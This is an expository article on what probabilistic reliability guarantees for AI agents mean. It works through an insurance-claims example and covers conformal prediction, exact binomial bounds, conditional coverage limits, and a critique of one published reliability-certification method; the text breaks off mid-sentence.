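# Probabilistic guarantees for AI agent decisions and what confidence levels mean for deployment

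## What can a probability attached to an agent's decision mean?

A probabilistic guarantee for an AI agent is a statement about how often the agent's decisions are wrong, based on test data or a mathematical model. Developers and researchers usually shorten it to a phrase such as "95% reliable" or "wrong actions held below 5%", which leaves out what the percentage refers to. It may describe the agent's whole workload, one particular decision, a list of possible answers, or the test that produced the number. The same test results can support one of these readings and not another.

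An agent is an AI system that takes actions rather than only answering questions, often over several steps and with tools. Most of today's agents run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a model working as an agent breaks a goal into a plan, calls other software, looks up documents, keeps a memory and carries out many steps in a row. The agent's decision is what it finally does with a case.

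Consider an agent that decides insurance claims. It reads the form and the policy, looks up the customer's record, and either pays an amount or refuses. Before launch, the insurer takes 100 old claims, runs the agent once on each, and asks an experienced adjuster to mark every decision right or wrong. The adjuster marks 96 right. After launch, the agent will make 1,000 decisions a day.

The correctness criterion is the rule the adjuster uses to mark decisions. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, writes it as a function that returns 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for any other. If the answer to a sum is 42, "42.0" and "forty-two" score 1 and "43" scores 0. The criterion is harder to set for claims. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a payment of $1,180 is right if the adjuster would have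 paid $1,200, and the count of 96 means nothing until they do. The count also depends on whether the adjuster notices every bad decision. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, requires perfect failure detection for this kind of statistics. If the adjuster overlooks two bad decisions, a count that should be 94 is recorded as 96.

The 100 marked claims form the calibration set, the labelled cases a tester uses to compute a certificate. A certificate is a statement that bounds how often the agent errs, under stated assumptions.

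### Four statements that all shorten to "95%"

The simplest reading is that the agent is right in 95% of cases. Which claim arrives is random, and so is the agent's response, because a language model picks its words partly by chance and can treat the same claim differently on two runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) models this as two draws, first a task and then a run on that task, and accuracy is the average over both. Suppose nine claims in ten are routine and the agent gets 99% of those right, but only 69% of the complicated ones. Its accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.69 = 0.96. This overall accuracy doesn't show how much worse the agent does on complicated claims, and it would fall in a month with more of them even if the agent had not changed.

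An agent's score can change noticeably from one run to the next by chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) tested six agent configurations, running each ten times on the same set of software-repair tasks. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Some of that variation remained at "temperature 0", the setting that should make a model always choose its most likely next word. So the insurer's 96 could have been 95 or 97 on another run over the same claims.

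More passes would cure that, but only that. In NIST's *New Report* (2026), the US standards agency separates benchmark accuracy, which concerns the fixed test questions, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider population of similar questions. The insurer has tested the former and cares about the latter. Milletarì and Kundu's variance formula shows how far reruns help. With M test claims and N runs on each, the variance of the measured accuracy is

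(τ² + s²/N) / M,

where τ² is the variance of the success probability from claim to claim and s² is the average variance of a single run's outcome. Raising N shrinks only the s² term. For the mix of routine and complicated claims above, one run on each of 100 randomly chosen claims gives a standard error of about 2.0 percentage points. Endless reruns of the same 100 claims bring it down to 0.9, and there it stays.

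Counting an agent's errors can show that its accuracy figure is false. If the agent is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent of each other, it should make about 50 wrong decisions in a day of 1,000, give or take 14. A day with 58 errors is therefore no evidence against the figure, but a day with 90 would be very unlikely if the figure were correct.

An agent can also attach a probability to a single decision, such as 95% confidence that refusing a particular claim is right. In the definition that Lin and colleagues use, these probabilities are calibrated if a fraction p of all decisions given confidence p are right, or Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for a right decision. The randomness comes from which cases end up marked 95% and from the agent's sampling, which produces both the decision and the confidence. One wrong refusal at 95% therefore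 doesn't show that the confidence is miscalibrated. An auditor has to collect the decisions marked 95% and count how many are right. If only 80 of 100 are, the stated confidence is probably miscalibrated.

An agent that attached 96% confidence to every claim would be perfectly calibrated if it were right 96% of the time, but its scores would not help the insurer choose which claims to check. That requires discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to separate right decisions from wrong ones. Both properties have to be tested, and Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a simple baseline.

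Some guarantees apply to a list of candidate decisions, such as "pay $900, pay $1,200, or refuse", rather than to a single decision. The list is guaranteed to contain a right answer 95% of the time, a frequency statisticians call "coverage". The usual way to get it is conformal prediction, which uses the calibration set to decide how long the lists must be. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) stresses that the guarantee holds however bad the underlying model is, but a bad model gets long lists. High coverage alone doesn't make a list useful, since a list of every possible decision has 100% coverage.

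Here both the calibration set and the new claim are random, and the 95% is an average over both. An insurer could therefore build lists for thousands of new claims, find that only 93% contain a right answer, and still not have disproved the statement. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) explains that an unlucky calibration set gives lower coverage than a typical one. A proper test would repeat the exercise with many new calibration sets, which is hard for someone who has only 100 marked claims.

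When the list has only one entry, coverage is the same as accuracy. Mouzouni uses this to give each system a single "reliability level". The tester asks the system each question several times and keeps the most frequent answer, and a person then marks 50 to 100 of these answers. The reliability level is the number of correct answers divided by n + 1, where n is the number marked. If the insurer's 96 correct decisions had been produced this way, the reliability level would be 96/101, or 95.05%, and the agent could be advertised as "95% reliable".

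The last reading is that the tester is 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below some bound. This statement needs both the error bound and the confidence in it, but people tend to drop one when they shorten it. For 4 errors in 100 cases, the standard exact binomial calculation gives a 95% upper bound of just under 9%. So although the observed error rate implies 40 wrong decisions a day, the tester cannot rule out 85 at this level of confidence.

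The randomness is now in the test, in which 100 claims it included and how the agent's runs on them went. The error rate is fixed but unknown. A larger audit that found an error rate of 12% would show that the bound was false. The 95% confidence level could still be correct, because a procedure with 95% confidence may give a false bound one time in twenty. Only a track record could show that the confidence level was wrong, for instance if a tester had issued 200 such bounds and 30 later proved false.

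### From old claims to new ones

We can use 100 old claims to draw conclusions about tomorrow's only if the old and new claims could equally well have arrived in any order. Suppose someone shakes a bag of clementines well, takes out 100 and finds four rotten. The next one out is as likely to be rotten as any of those 100 were, because the shaking could just as well have put it among them. If the bag had been left unshaken with the good fruit on top, the first 100 would be a poor guide to the rest.

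Statisticians call the cases in the shaken bag exchangeable, which means that the test cases and future cases could be reordered in any way without changing their joint probabilities. Angelopoulos and colleagues name two common ways to get exchangeable cases, which are drawing at random without replacement from a finite collection, as with the clementines, and drawing each case independently from the same distribution. Exchangeable cases need not be independent (each rotten clementine drawn leaves one fewer in the bag), but no position in the sequence may be special. Mouzouni's formula uses 101 rather than 100 because exchangeability makes the new claim one more item in the same shuffle as the 100 test claims.

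The insurer has exchangeability if it picks its 100 claims at random from the same stream that the agent will face. It loses exchangeability if the claims date from a quiet summer and the agent starts work in the storm season, or if a manager chose files that looked complete. Even small departures can matter. Ladkin describes software with a maintenance mode that a rare combination of inputs switches on. The developer's failure-free operating history doesn't include that combination. The software then fails for a customer whose inputs match the history except that they occasionally include the combination.

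### Confidence is not the probability that the claim is true

In frequentist theory, a probability is a long-run frequency. "95% confident that the error rate is below 9%" therefore means that the procedure used to compute the 9% bound gives true statements 95% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the error rate is below 9%. Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory in the 1930s, asked whether the 95% could be assigned to an interval already computed from data, and replied, "The answer is obviously in the negative."

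*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) quotes him and shows why with the example of a lost submarine. The submarine is 10 metres long and has a rescue hatch exactly in the middle. Two air bubbles rise from random points along its length, and the rescuers must infer from them where the hatch is. One procedure is to use the stretch between the two bubbles as the interval. Each bubble is equally likely to come from either side of the hatch, so the interval contains the hatch half of the time, and the procedure has a confidence level of 50%. If the bubbles surface 9 metres apart, the interval is certain to contain the hatch, because no point of the submarine is more than 5 metres from it. If they surface half a metre apart, the same procedure is right only about 5% of the time. The 50% was accurate before the bubbles appeared, but it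 doesn't take into account the distance between them, which the rescuers now know.

Assigning a probability to the claim itself requires a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible error rate before the test. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, call this a further assumption. Bayesian statisticians, who treat probability as a degree of belief, update the prior with the data. If the insurer initially considers every error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, then after 4 errors in 100 cases the probability of a rate below 9% is about 95.5%. If instead earlier versions of the agent erred in 10% of cases, and the insurer gives this experience the weight of 100 further test claims, the probability is about 86%, although the test results and the frequentist confidence level are the same.

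*P values, confidence intervals, or confidence levels for hypotheses?* (2009) proposes dropping the distinction and defining a confidence level as an estimate of the probability that the hypothesis is true. Ladkin similarly interprets 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software has the property in question. For the claims agent, the confidence level and the probability agree to within a percentage point under the flat prior. But that prior treats an error rate above 50% as just as likely as one below it, which is an odd assumption about software that is about to launch. Treating confidence as probability also goes wrong as soon as the insurer has relevant information from another source.

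People very often misread confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how researchers, students and professionals interpret such results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% confidence interval, including that the true value lies inside it with 95% probability. About 2% recognised all six as false, and experience made almost no difference. Other researchers have criticised the questionnaire's method, though later surveys in Spain and China found similar misunderstandings.

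### An error is not yet a harm

All four readings share a limitation because the correctness criterion records only whether each decision is right or wrong. Suppose two claims agents each decide 96 of 100 claims correctly. One overpays four customers by $20 each. The other overpays three customers by $20 each and wrongly denies the claim of a fourth, whose house has burned down. A tester who computes a certificate from the number of correct decisions alone would give both agents the same one.

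The harm from an error also depends on what happens next. If an insurer wrongly refuses a claim, a customer who appeals and has the decision corrected within a week suffers some annoyance and takes up an hour of an adjuster's time, but a customer who gives up may lose their home. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object to judging agents by one accuracy score because it does not measure whether an agent behaves the same way from run to run, whether it fails predictably or whether there is any limit to how bad its errors get. Milletarì and Kundu's own framework covers only success rates, and they say that analysing success rates supports an evaluation of failure severity but does not replace it.

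## What does a reliability certificate computed from test cases guarantee?

A tester can correctly compute two different reliability certificates from the insurer's 96 right decisions in 100. Conformal prediction gives 95%, which is an average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn. The exact binomial calculation gives 91%, which is lower because it allows for the possibility that this particular set made the agent look more reliable than it is.

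### How conformal prediction turns ranked scores into coverage

In split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, a developer builds a model with part of the data and keeps the rest for calibration. The insurer's agent already exists, so all 100 claims can be used for calibration. Suppose the insurer wants a range of payments for each claim that contains the right payment 95% of the time.

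The tester gives each claim a score that is higher the further the agent was from the right answer. Here the score can be the difference in dollars between the agent's payment and the adjuster's. The tester then sorts the 100 scores from smallest to largest and takes as the threshold the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where n is the number of calibration claims, α is the share of misses the insurer will tolerate, and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 100 and α = 0.05, this is 95.95 rounded up, so the threshold is the 96th smallest score. If that score is $150, the range for a new claim is the agent's payment plus or minus $150.

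If the claims are exchangeable, the new claim's score is equally likely to take any of the 101 positions when ranked with the other 100. The range contains the right payment exactly when the new score is no larger than the threshold, which happens when it is among the 96 smallest of the 101. The probability of that is 96/101, or 95.05%. Using the 95th smallest score as the threshold would give 95/101, or 94.06%, which is too low, so the formula uses n + 1 instead of n. In general, the coverage is at least 1 − α. If no two scores are equal, it is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise the coverage.

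The argument holds for any agent and any distribution of the dollar differences, which is why statisticians call the method "distribution-free", but it requires the 101 positions to be equally likely. If the developer had tuned the agent on the same 100 claims, those claims would tend to have smaller scores than the new one, and the new score would land near the top too often. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid this by computing the scores only on data not used to fit the model.

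If the agent ranks several candidate decisions, the score can be the right decision's position in the ranking instead of an amount of money. If the agent ranks the right decision first for at least 96 of the 100 claims, the 96th smallest score is 1, and a list containing only the top-ranked decision meets the 95% target.

### What one calibration set can guarantee

The insurer will calibrate once and use the result for thousands of claims, so it needs to know how far the coverage from a single calibration set can fall below the average. Hulsman derives the answer from work on order statistics dating to the 1940s. If each claim's score is replaced by the share of all future claims with a smaller score, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores looked like. The coverage from the 96th smallest score is therefore the 96th smallest of 100 random numbers between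 0 and 1. Its distribution is Beta(96, 5), with an average of 96/101 and a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points.

Even if every assumption holds, about 44% of calibration sets of this size give a true coverage below 95%, about 16% give less than 93%, and about 2.4% give less than 90%. These figures are for scores without ties. With ties, the coverage is at least as high. A calibration set of 1,000 claims reduces the standard deviation of the true coverage to about 0.7 percentage points.

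The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound takes this luck into account. For each possible error rate, the tester calculates how likely an agent with that rate would be to make four or fewer errors in 100 independent claims. The probability is 44% at an error rate of 5%, 16% at 7%, and 2.4% at 10%. The bound is the error rate at which this probability falls to 5%, which is 8.9% here. The insurer can therefore be 95% confident that the agent is right at least 91.1% of the time. This bound is one-sided. The two-sided 95% interval for the error rate runs from 1.1% to 9.9%, because it splits the remaining 5% equally between its two ends.

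These probabilities are the same as the ones for the calibration sets. The 96th smallest of 100 random numbers lies below some value L exactly when at most four of the numbers lie above L. Each number lies above L with probability 1 − L, just as each claim goes wrong with probability 1 − L if the agent's accuracy is L. Hence

P(Beta(96, 5) ≤ L) = P(Bin(100, 1 − L) ≤ 4),

where Bin(100, 1 − L) is the number of errors in 100 claims. The lower bound of 91.1% is the L at which both sides equal 5%, so it is also the 5% quantile of Beta(96, 5). The reliability level of 95.05% is the mean of the same distribution.

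Conformal prediction can also provide the stricter kind of guarantee. Hulsman shows how to choose the threshold so that coverage is at least 95% for 95% of calibration sets, which statisticians call a tolerance region. With 100 claims, the tester has to use the 99th smallest score instead of the 96th. If decisions are simply marked right or wrong, the agent can make at most one error in the 100 claims and still meet this standard. If the agent errs in 4% of cases, the insurer needs roughly 1,400 marked claims before it can state with 95% confidence that the agent is right at least 95% of the time. Demonstrating a much lower error rate takes far more claims.

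### Mouzouni's reliability level

In February 2026, Mouzouni published the most direct attempt to turn conformal prediction into a single number for AI systems. The method treats the system as a black box, so the tester must be able to ask it questions but doesn't need access to its internals.

The tester asks each question K times, with K = 10 in the main experiments, and groups answers that mean the same thing. Simple rules can group numbers or multiple-choice letters. For free text, the tester can cluster similar answers or have another language model sort them. The tester then ranks the groups by size. A calibration question's score is the rank of the group that contains the right answer, or infinity if the right answer never came up.

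Repetition helps when the system is usually right. If each run gives the right answer with probability p above one half, the probability that the right answer is not the most common after K runs is at most exp(−2K(p − ½)²). For p = 0.7, this bound falls to 1% at 58 runs. If one particular wrong answer is more likely than the right one, more runs make that wrong answer more likely to be the most common. Mouzouni calls such errors "stable hallucinations". In the experiments, going from one run to 20 cut the error rate from 6.4% to 4.6% on school mathematics but only from 21.2% to 20.0% on a test of general knowledge.

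A person then marks each top answer right or wrong, which Mouzouni says takes seconds per item. The reliability level is the number of right answers divided by n + 1, and Mouzouni treats it as the 1 − α of the conformal guarantee. These marks are not enough for longer lists, because the tester has to know where the right answer ranked when it was not first to decide whether a list needs two entries or three.

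Mouzouni tested five models on up to five public benchmarks each, using the benchmarks' own answers and up to 500 calibration questions instead of the short human check. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. TruthfulQA asks open-ended factual questions, the BigBench task used here is recommending films, and HumanEval asks for short computer programs. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the only model in the main comparison tested on all five benchmarks. The coverage figures are for lists with a 90% coverage target.

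| Benchmark | Calibration questions | Reliability level | Top answer right on new questions | Coverage of lists | Right answer never appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 408 | 96.8% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 0.5% |
| GSM8K | 500 | 94.6% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 2.4% |
| MMLU | 500 | 83.4% | 79.8% | 83.8% | 15.2% |
| BigBench | 125 | 75.4% | 76.8% | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| HumanEval | 82 | 69.9% | 64.6% | 70.7% | 26.8% |

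The smallest model in the same family, GPT-4.1-nano, received 89.8% on GSM8K and 66.5% on MMLU. Among models with downloadable weights, Llama 4 Maverick received 95.4% on GSM8K and 66.7% on MMLU, and Mistral Small received 93.8% on GSM8K and 77.8% on MMLU.

So the number separates strong systems from weak ones when the difference is large, but it is less dependable when the difference is small. Mouzouni writes that less capable models within each family are less reliable, but the mid-sized GPT-4.1-mini scored 96.0% on GSM8K, beating the larger GPT-4.1 by seven questions in 500. A company that required 95% would have approved the smaller model and rejected the larger one.

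### Is the system right "at least" that often?

Mouzouni describes the reliability level as a lower bound on how often the top answer will be right. Cohorte AI, the company Mouzouni is affiliated with, promises the same to users of its testing software. According to Cohorte AI's *TrustGate*, a result of 94.6% means the top answer is correct for at least 94.6% of questions.

The conformal theorem does not support this claim. It applies to an α that the tester fixes before seeing the calibration scores, but the reliability level takes its α from those scores. Suppose the claims agent's true accuracy is 95%. It will get 96 or more right in a test of 100 claims about 44% of the time, and each of those tests will give a reliability level above 95%, so it will be false that the agent is right "at least" that often. With 500 test claims, the reliability level is still too high about 47% of the time,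 though by a smaller amount.

A weaker claim is still true, which is that the reliability level is a good estimate of the agent's accuracy with a small downward correction. If the accuracy is p, the level averages np/(n + 1) over tests of n cases. For 96 right answers in 100, the correction is less than one percentage point, while the test's random error is about two points.

In Mouzouni's own results on MMLU, the reliability level was 83.4%, but the top answer was right for only 79.8% of the new questions. On HumanEval the figures were 69.9% and 64.6%. Mouzouni puts the gap between the reliability level and test coverage at no more than 1/(n + 1), which is 0.2 points for 500 questions. The actual shortfalls of 3.6 and 5.3 points are ordinary for samples of this size and don't suggest a problem with the experiment, but they do show that 1/(n + 1) is not the margin of error. Exact binomial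 lower bounds from the same calibration questions would have been about 81% for MMLU and 61% for HumanEval. The HumanEval result is above its bound, and the MMLU result is about a point below, which could easily be chance because the 79.8% is itself an estimate from 500 questions.

The same confusion affects Mouzouni's claim that 19 calibration questions are enough to outperform a language model judge whose scores are off by five percentage points on average. Mouzouni compares that error with 1/(19 + 1), which is also five points, but 1/(n + 1) limits only how far average coverage can exceed the target. With 19 questions and a 95% target, one calibration set in twenty gives true coverage below about 85%.

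Even if the insurer fixes 95% in advance and launches the agent only if single-entry lists pass, the theorem guarantees 95% coverage only on average over all tests, not over the launches alone. An agent that is right 90% of the time has a 2.4% chance of getting at least 96 of 100 claims right, and the insurer would then launch it even though its accuracy is below 95%. The conformal average is still above 95%, because in the other 97.6% of tests the threshold is higher and the lists are longer. But the insurer never uses those longer lists, so it doesn't benefit from their coverage.

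Cohorte AI nevertheless recommends this kind of gate. Its *TrustGate* download page shows developers how to block a release automatically if the reliability level is below 90%, and describes the certificate as "a mathematical proof". In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company sets a minimum of 100 questions, half of them for calibration, but recommends 500 or more. Under Mouzouni's formula, a system must answer at least 46 of 50 calibration questions correctly to pass a 90% gate. A system that is right only 88% of the time will pass in about 27% of tests.

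Cohorte AI's guide to the method, *Concepts*, also contains an arithmetic error. For 49 right answers out of 50, it computes 49/(49 + 1) = 98.0%, which is just the raw share of right answers. Mouzouni's formula gives 49/51, or 96.1%, and the exact binomial lower bound at 95% confidence is 90.9%. A reader of the guide would believe that the system errs at most twice in 100 questions, when the test result is also consistent with about nine errors in 100.

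Statisticians are developing methods that let people choose the confidence level after seeing the data. Gauthier, a researcher at the French institute Inria, describes one that uses e-values, a measure of evidence that allows this choice. For a simple pass-or-fail decision, the binomial bound is enough.

### Why coverage missed the target on three benchmarks

The lists in the table were supposed to contain a right answer 90% of the time. They did on TruthfulQA and GSM8K, but they contained one only 83.8% of the time on MMLU, 79.2% on BigBench and 70.7% on HumanEval. Random variation between calibration sets can't explain shortfalls this large.

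Mouzouni attributes these misses to questions that the model cannot solve. On HumanEval, none of 20 attempts produced a working program for 26.8% of the problems, so no list of the model's answers could contain a right one. Among the remaining problems, coverage was 96.7%. It was at least 98% on the other four benchmarks.

This explains the numbers, but the conformal theorem also allows for unsolvable questions. Their scores are infinite, and if they make up more than 10% of the calibration set, the threshold for 90% coverage is infinite too. The list must then include every possible answer. On MMLU that would mean returning all four options, which gives 100% coverage but is useless. In the experiments the lists could contain only answers that the model had produced, so the threshold stayed finite and the theorem no longer applied. Mouzouni acknowledges that there is no coverage guarantee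 on these three benchmarks, yet concludes that the guarantees held in all 15 combinations of model and task.

The high coverage on solvable questions is also less impressive than it looks. For HumanEval, the software sorts programs into only two groups, those that pass the tests and those that fail. A list that includes both groups covers every problem for which at least one of the ten programs works. "Solvable" means that at least one of 20 programs works, so such a list misses a solvable problem only if all the working programs were outside those ten.

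A deployer also cannot use the distinction between solvable and unsolvable questions, because identifying an unsolvable question requires knowing the right answer and seeing that the model never gives it. When a new insurance claim comes in, the insurer can't tell whether it is one the agent always gets wrong, since ten identical wrong refusals look the same as ten identical right ones. Mouzouni accepts this and recommends using the reliability level to decide on deployment, and the coverage on solvable questions for diagnosis afterwards.

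Mouzouni reports different coverage figures for GPT-4.1 on MMLU without explaining why they differ. The main results give 83.8%. A later analysis, averaged over 100 random splits of the questions into calibration and test sets, gives 97.9% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and a comparison of scoring methods gives 98.0%. All three use the same model, target and number of questions. If the right answer never appeared for 15.2% of the questions, coverage cannot have been much above 85%, so the later figures probably measure something else. They are close to the 98.8% that Mouzouni reports for solvable questions alone.

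### Which questions, which answers and which system?

Mouzouni introduces the method as requiring no assumptions about the data distribution, but the formal part of the paper requires exchangeability between the calibration and deployment cases. A certificate from a public benchmark is therefore little evidence of how reliably a system will handle an insurer's claims, and Mouzouni advises companies to calibrate on questions from their own field. A company can also lose exchangeability by updating the system after calibration.

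The guarantee depends on where a company gets those questions. Cohorte AI suggests taking them from records of real use, which it rightly calls the most representative source, but it also suggests asking a language model to invent realistic ones. An invented set of claims might contain few illegible receipts or contradictory police reports. Because invented claims aren't drawn from the stream of claims the agent will face, the rank argument gives no guarantee for that stream, however many invented claims the agent gets right.

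The software can also replace the human marker with a language model, an option Cohorte AI describes as "fast but less rigorous". On HumanEval, a model judge gave a score of 91.5% because it approved well-formed programs that didn't work. When Mouzouni ran the programs, 64.6% passed. A certificate based on such a judge would bound how often the judge disapproves, which can differ from how often the agent is wrong.

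Grouping the answers can hide errors in a similar way if the software merges right and wrong answers. If it puts every decision to pay a claim in one group, "pay $900" and "pay $1,200" count as the same answer, and the certificate covers the decision to pay but not the amount. Mouzouni argues that bad grouping only makes lists longer and leaves the coverage guarantee intact, but that is true only when the software splits one answer into several groups. On HumanEval and TruthfulQA, the grouping relied on knowing which answers were right, and a company that could sort its agent's live decisions this way would not need a certificate. The software grouped HumanEval programs by whether they passed the tests, and a language model sorted the TruthfulQA answers into correct and incorrect.

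The reliability level describes the most frequent of several answers, so it applies only if the deployed system also runs several times and returns its most frequent answer. Mouzouni nevertheless calls the repeated runs a one-time evaluation cost, and Cohorte AI's software has a mode that runs the system once and attaches the reliability level to the result. On GSM8K, using a single run makes a difference of less than two percentage points, but the difference could be larger for an agent whose decisions vary more from run to run.

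Voting would also be awkward for the claims agent. Ten runs on each of 1,000 claims would mean 10,000 runs a day, and an agent that sends money must not pay the same claim ten times. The insurer would have to let the agent propose decisions without carrying them out, then execute only the decision that wins the vote. In its original test, the insurer ran the agent once on each claim, as it will after launch, so the binomial bound of 91.1% applies directly to that setup.

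None of Mouzouni's experiments tested agents that take actions over several steps. All five benchmarks consist of single questions with single answers, and Mouzouni leaves longer interactions to future work. The mathematics would also apply to whole tasks if a tester could draw the tasks at random and mark each completed one as right or wrong. Experiments would have to determine whether answers from a multi-step agent can be grouped sensibly, and whether repeated runs agree often enough for a vote to help.

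### Certificates that state both numbers

Other researchers state the error bound and the confidence in it as separate numbers. In *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin and Bauer study a program that sends easy questions to a cheap language model and the rest to one that costs 24.5 times as much. They use the Clopper–Pearson calculation to choose the cut-off between the two groups, so that the cheap model's failure rate on the questions it receives stays below α with probability at least 1 − δ. The user chooses α and δ. In their tests on GSM8K and MMLU, the guarantee held for values of α from 5% to 50%.

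Zhang and Kang, in *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, apply this kind of certificate to agents. They define it as an upper bound that exceeds the true rate of unsafe behaviour with probability at least 1 − δ. In one test, they gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, 1,200 programming problems. They counted a solution as unsafe if it failed to compile, crashed or used forbidden functions, and found that 14.2% were unsafe.

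Zhang and Kang's bounds are harder to accept. One uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for averages, which adds √(ln(2/δ)/2n) to the observed rate. With n = 1,200 and δ = 0.05, that adds 3.9 percentage points to the observed 14.2% and gives a bound of 18.1%, but they report 17.1%. Their conformal bound of 15.4% is even harder to explain. Its formula takes a quantile of the individual scores, which are either 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe. If 14.2% of the scores are 1, the 95% quantile is 1, which would make the bound 100%.

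The exact binomial calculation gives about 16% for the same data. It also gives a much tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality when errors are rare. For the insurer's four errors in 100, Zhang and Kang's version of the Hoeffding formula gives an upper bound of 17.6%, almost twice the exact 8.9%.

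## Does an average guarantee tell you about the decision in front of you?

Suppose 20 of the insurer's 1,000 daily claims are urgent, for example because a fire has left a family without a home. An agent that is right 95% of the time makes about 50 mistakes a day. It could get all 20 urgent claims and 30 of the others wrong, and still be right 95% of the time.

The insurer's test of 100 claims might not expose such an agent. A random sample of that size contains two urgent claims on average, and 13% of such samples contain none. If the agent gets both urgent claims wrong, those mistakes account for only two of its four errors. If it gets both right, the exact binomial lower bound on its accuracy for urgent claims is still only 22%.

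The 95% guarantee is an average over all cases, which statisticians call "marginal". The family needs a conditional guarantee, which holds for a given case or group of cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The predicted ranges can be right for 95% of patients and still be wrong for every patient under 25.

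If an agent errs in a share ε of all cases, its error rate in a group that makes up a share δ of those cases can be as high as ε/δ. If the group's share is smaller than ε, the error rate in that group can be 100%.

### Why no method can guarantee each single decision

The ideal would be a payment range C(x) for each claim x such that

P(Y ∈ C(x) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x,

where X is everything the agent knows about the claim and Y is the right payment. Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that no useful method can achieve this without assumptions about the data. In the version that Barber and colleagues give, a method that meets this condition for every possible distribution must produce ranges of infinite expected length. This applies to almost every case whose exact description has zero probability of coming up again. Claim files, with their own letters, photographs and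 amounts, are in practice cases of this kind.

Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, trace the problem to the lack of repeated cases. Suppose the new claim is for a burst pipe in a heated greenhouse. None of the 100 calibration claims is identical to it, so they give no direct evidence of the right payment for it. Imagine a second world that differs from ours only in that the right payment for claims exactly like this one is $50,000 higher. The calibration set would almost certainly look the same in both worlds, so the method would produce the same range. But the guarantee has to hold in both, so the range must usually include both payments. The same argument works for any other payment, so each possible amount must be in the range with at least 95% probability.

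A method can meet that condition without using any information about the claim, by returning every possible amount with probability 95% and an empty range otherwise. The conditional guarantee is valid for every claim, but it is useless because neither output helps estimate the amount.

The second world seems far-fetched because we expect nearly identical claims to deserve nearly identical payments. That is a reasonable assumption about the distribution. Statisticians who make it can learn from neighbouring cases, and their methods approach the conditional target as the data grow. Conformal prediction doesn't make this assumption, so it can't give an informative guarantee for a single claim.

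Barber and colleagues also examined a weaker requirement, that coverage be at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of all cases. A crude way to meet it is to use ranges that miss in no more than αδ of all cases. Even if every miss falls in the same group, that group's miss rate is then at most α. For 95% coverage in every group of at least 10%, overall coverage has to be 99.5%, which usually makes the ranges much wider. Their main theorem shows that no method can do substantially better if it has to guarantee coverage in every group of that size. To guarantee 95% coverage in every group as small as the urgent claims, the insurer would need 99.9% overall coverage. With fewer than 999 calibration claims, the conformal range at that level includes every possible payment.

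### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

The insurer can get a guarantee for urgent claims by defining them as a group beforehand and calibrating separately on urgent and non-urgent claims. The ranking argument still works because a new urgent claim is exchangeable with the urgent claims in the calibration set.

This requires more labelled data. A finite 95% range for urgent claims requires at least 19 of them, and a random sample would have to contain about 950 claims to include that many. To be 95% confident that the agent is right on at least 95% of urgent claims, the insurer needs a sample of 59 urgent claims with no errors. It can label fewer claims by sampling only urgent ones, and 59 of those arrive in three days. But even an agent that is right on 98% of urgent claims has only a 30% chance of getting all 59 right.

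The number of groups grows quickly when the insurer combines characteristics. Two levels of urgency, eight types of policy and 25 regions make 400 groups. At 59 marked claims per group, the insurer would need 23,600 marked claims. If each group has its own certificate at 95% confidence, up to 20 of the 400 certificates could be false on average.

Groups may also overlap. In that case, Barber and colleagues calculate a threshold for each group that a claim belongs to and use the largest. The method gives useful ranges only if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data. Suppose the insurer describes each claim by d numbers and wants a guarantee for every sufficiently large cluster of similar claims, where a cluster is a ball in d-dimensional space. If d is at least 2n + 1, where n is the number of calibration claims, no method that works for all exchangeable data can do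 better than the crude solution. With 100 calibration claims, this happens once d reaches 201, and language models typically represent a text with more numbers than that.

The insurer must also be able to recognise a group before the agent decides. It can calibrate separately on claims with handwritten documents, but not on claims that the agent will misread. A group guarantee is still an average within the group. An agent that is right on 95% of urgent claims could be wrong on every urgent claim written in Portuguese, if those make up less than 5% of urgent claims.

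### Adjusting the threshold to the difficulty of the question

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) presents a method meant to prevent hard questions from getting less protection than easy ones. A language model produces several answers to a question, a second model (the verifier) scores them, and the method keeps the answers whose scores pass a threshold. Ordinary conformal prediction uses the same threshold for every question, but this method varies it with features of the question, such as a difficulty estimate based on the average verifier score.

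Their guarantee covers weighted averages instead of single questions. For every non-negative weighting f that is a linear combination of the chosen features,

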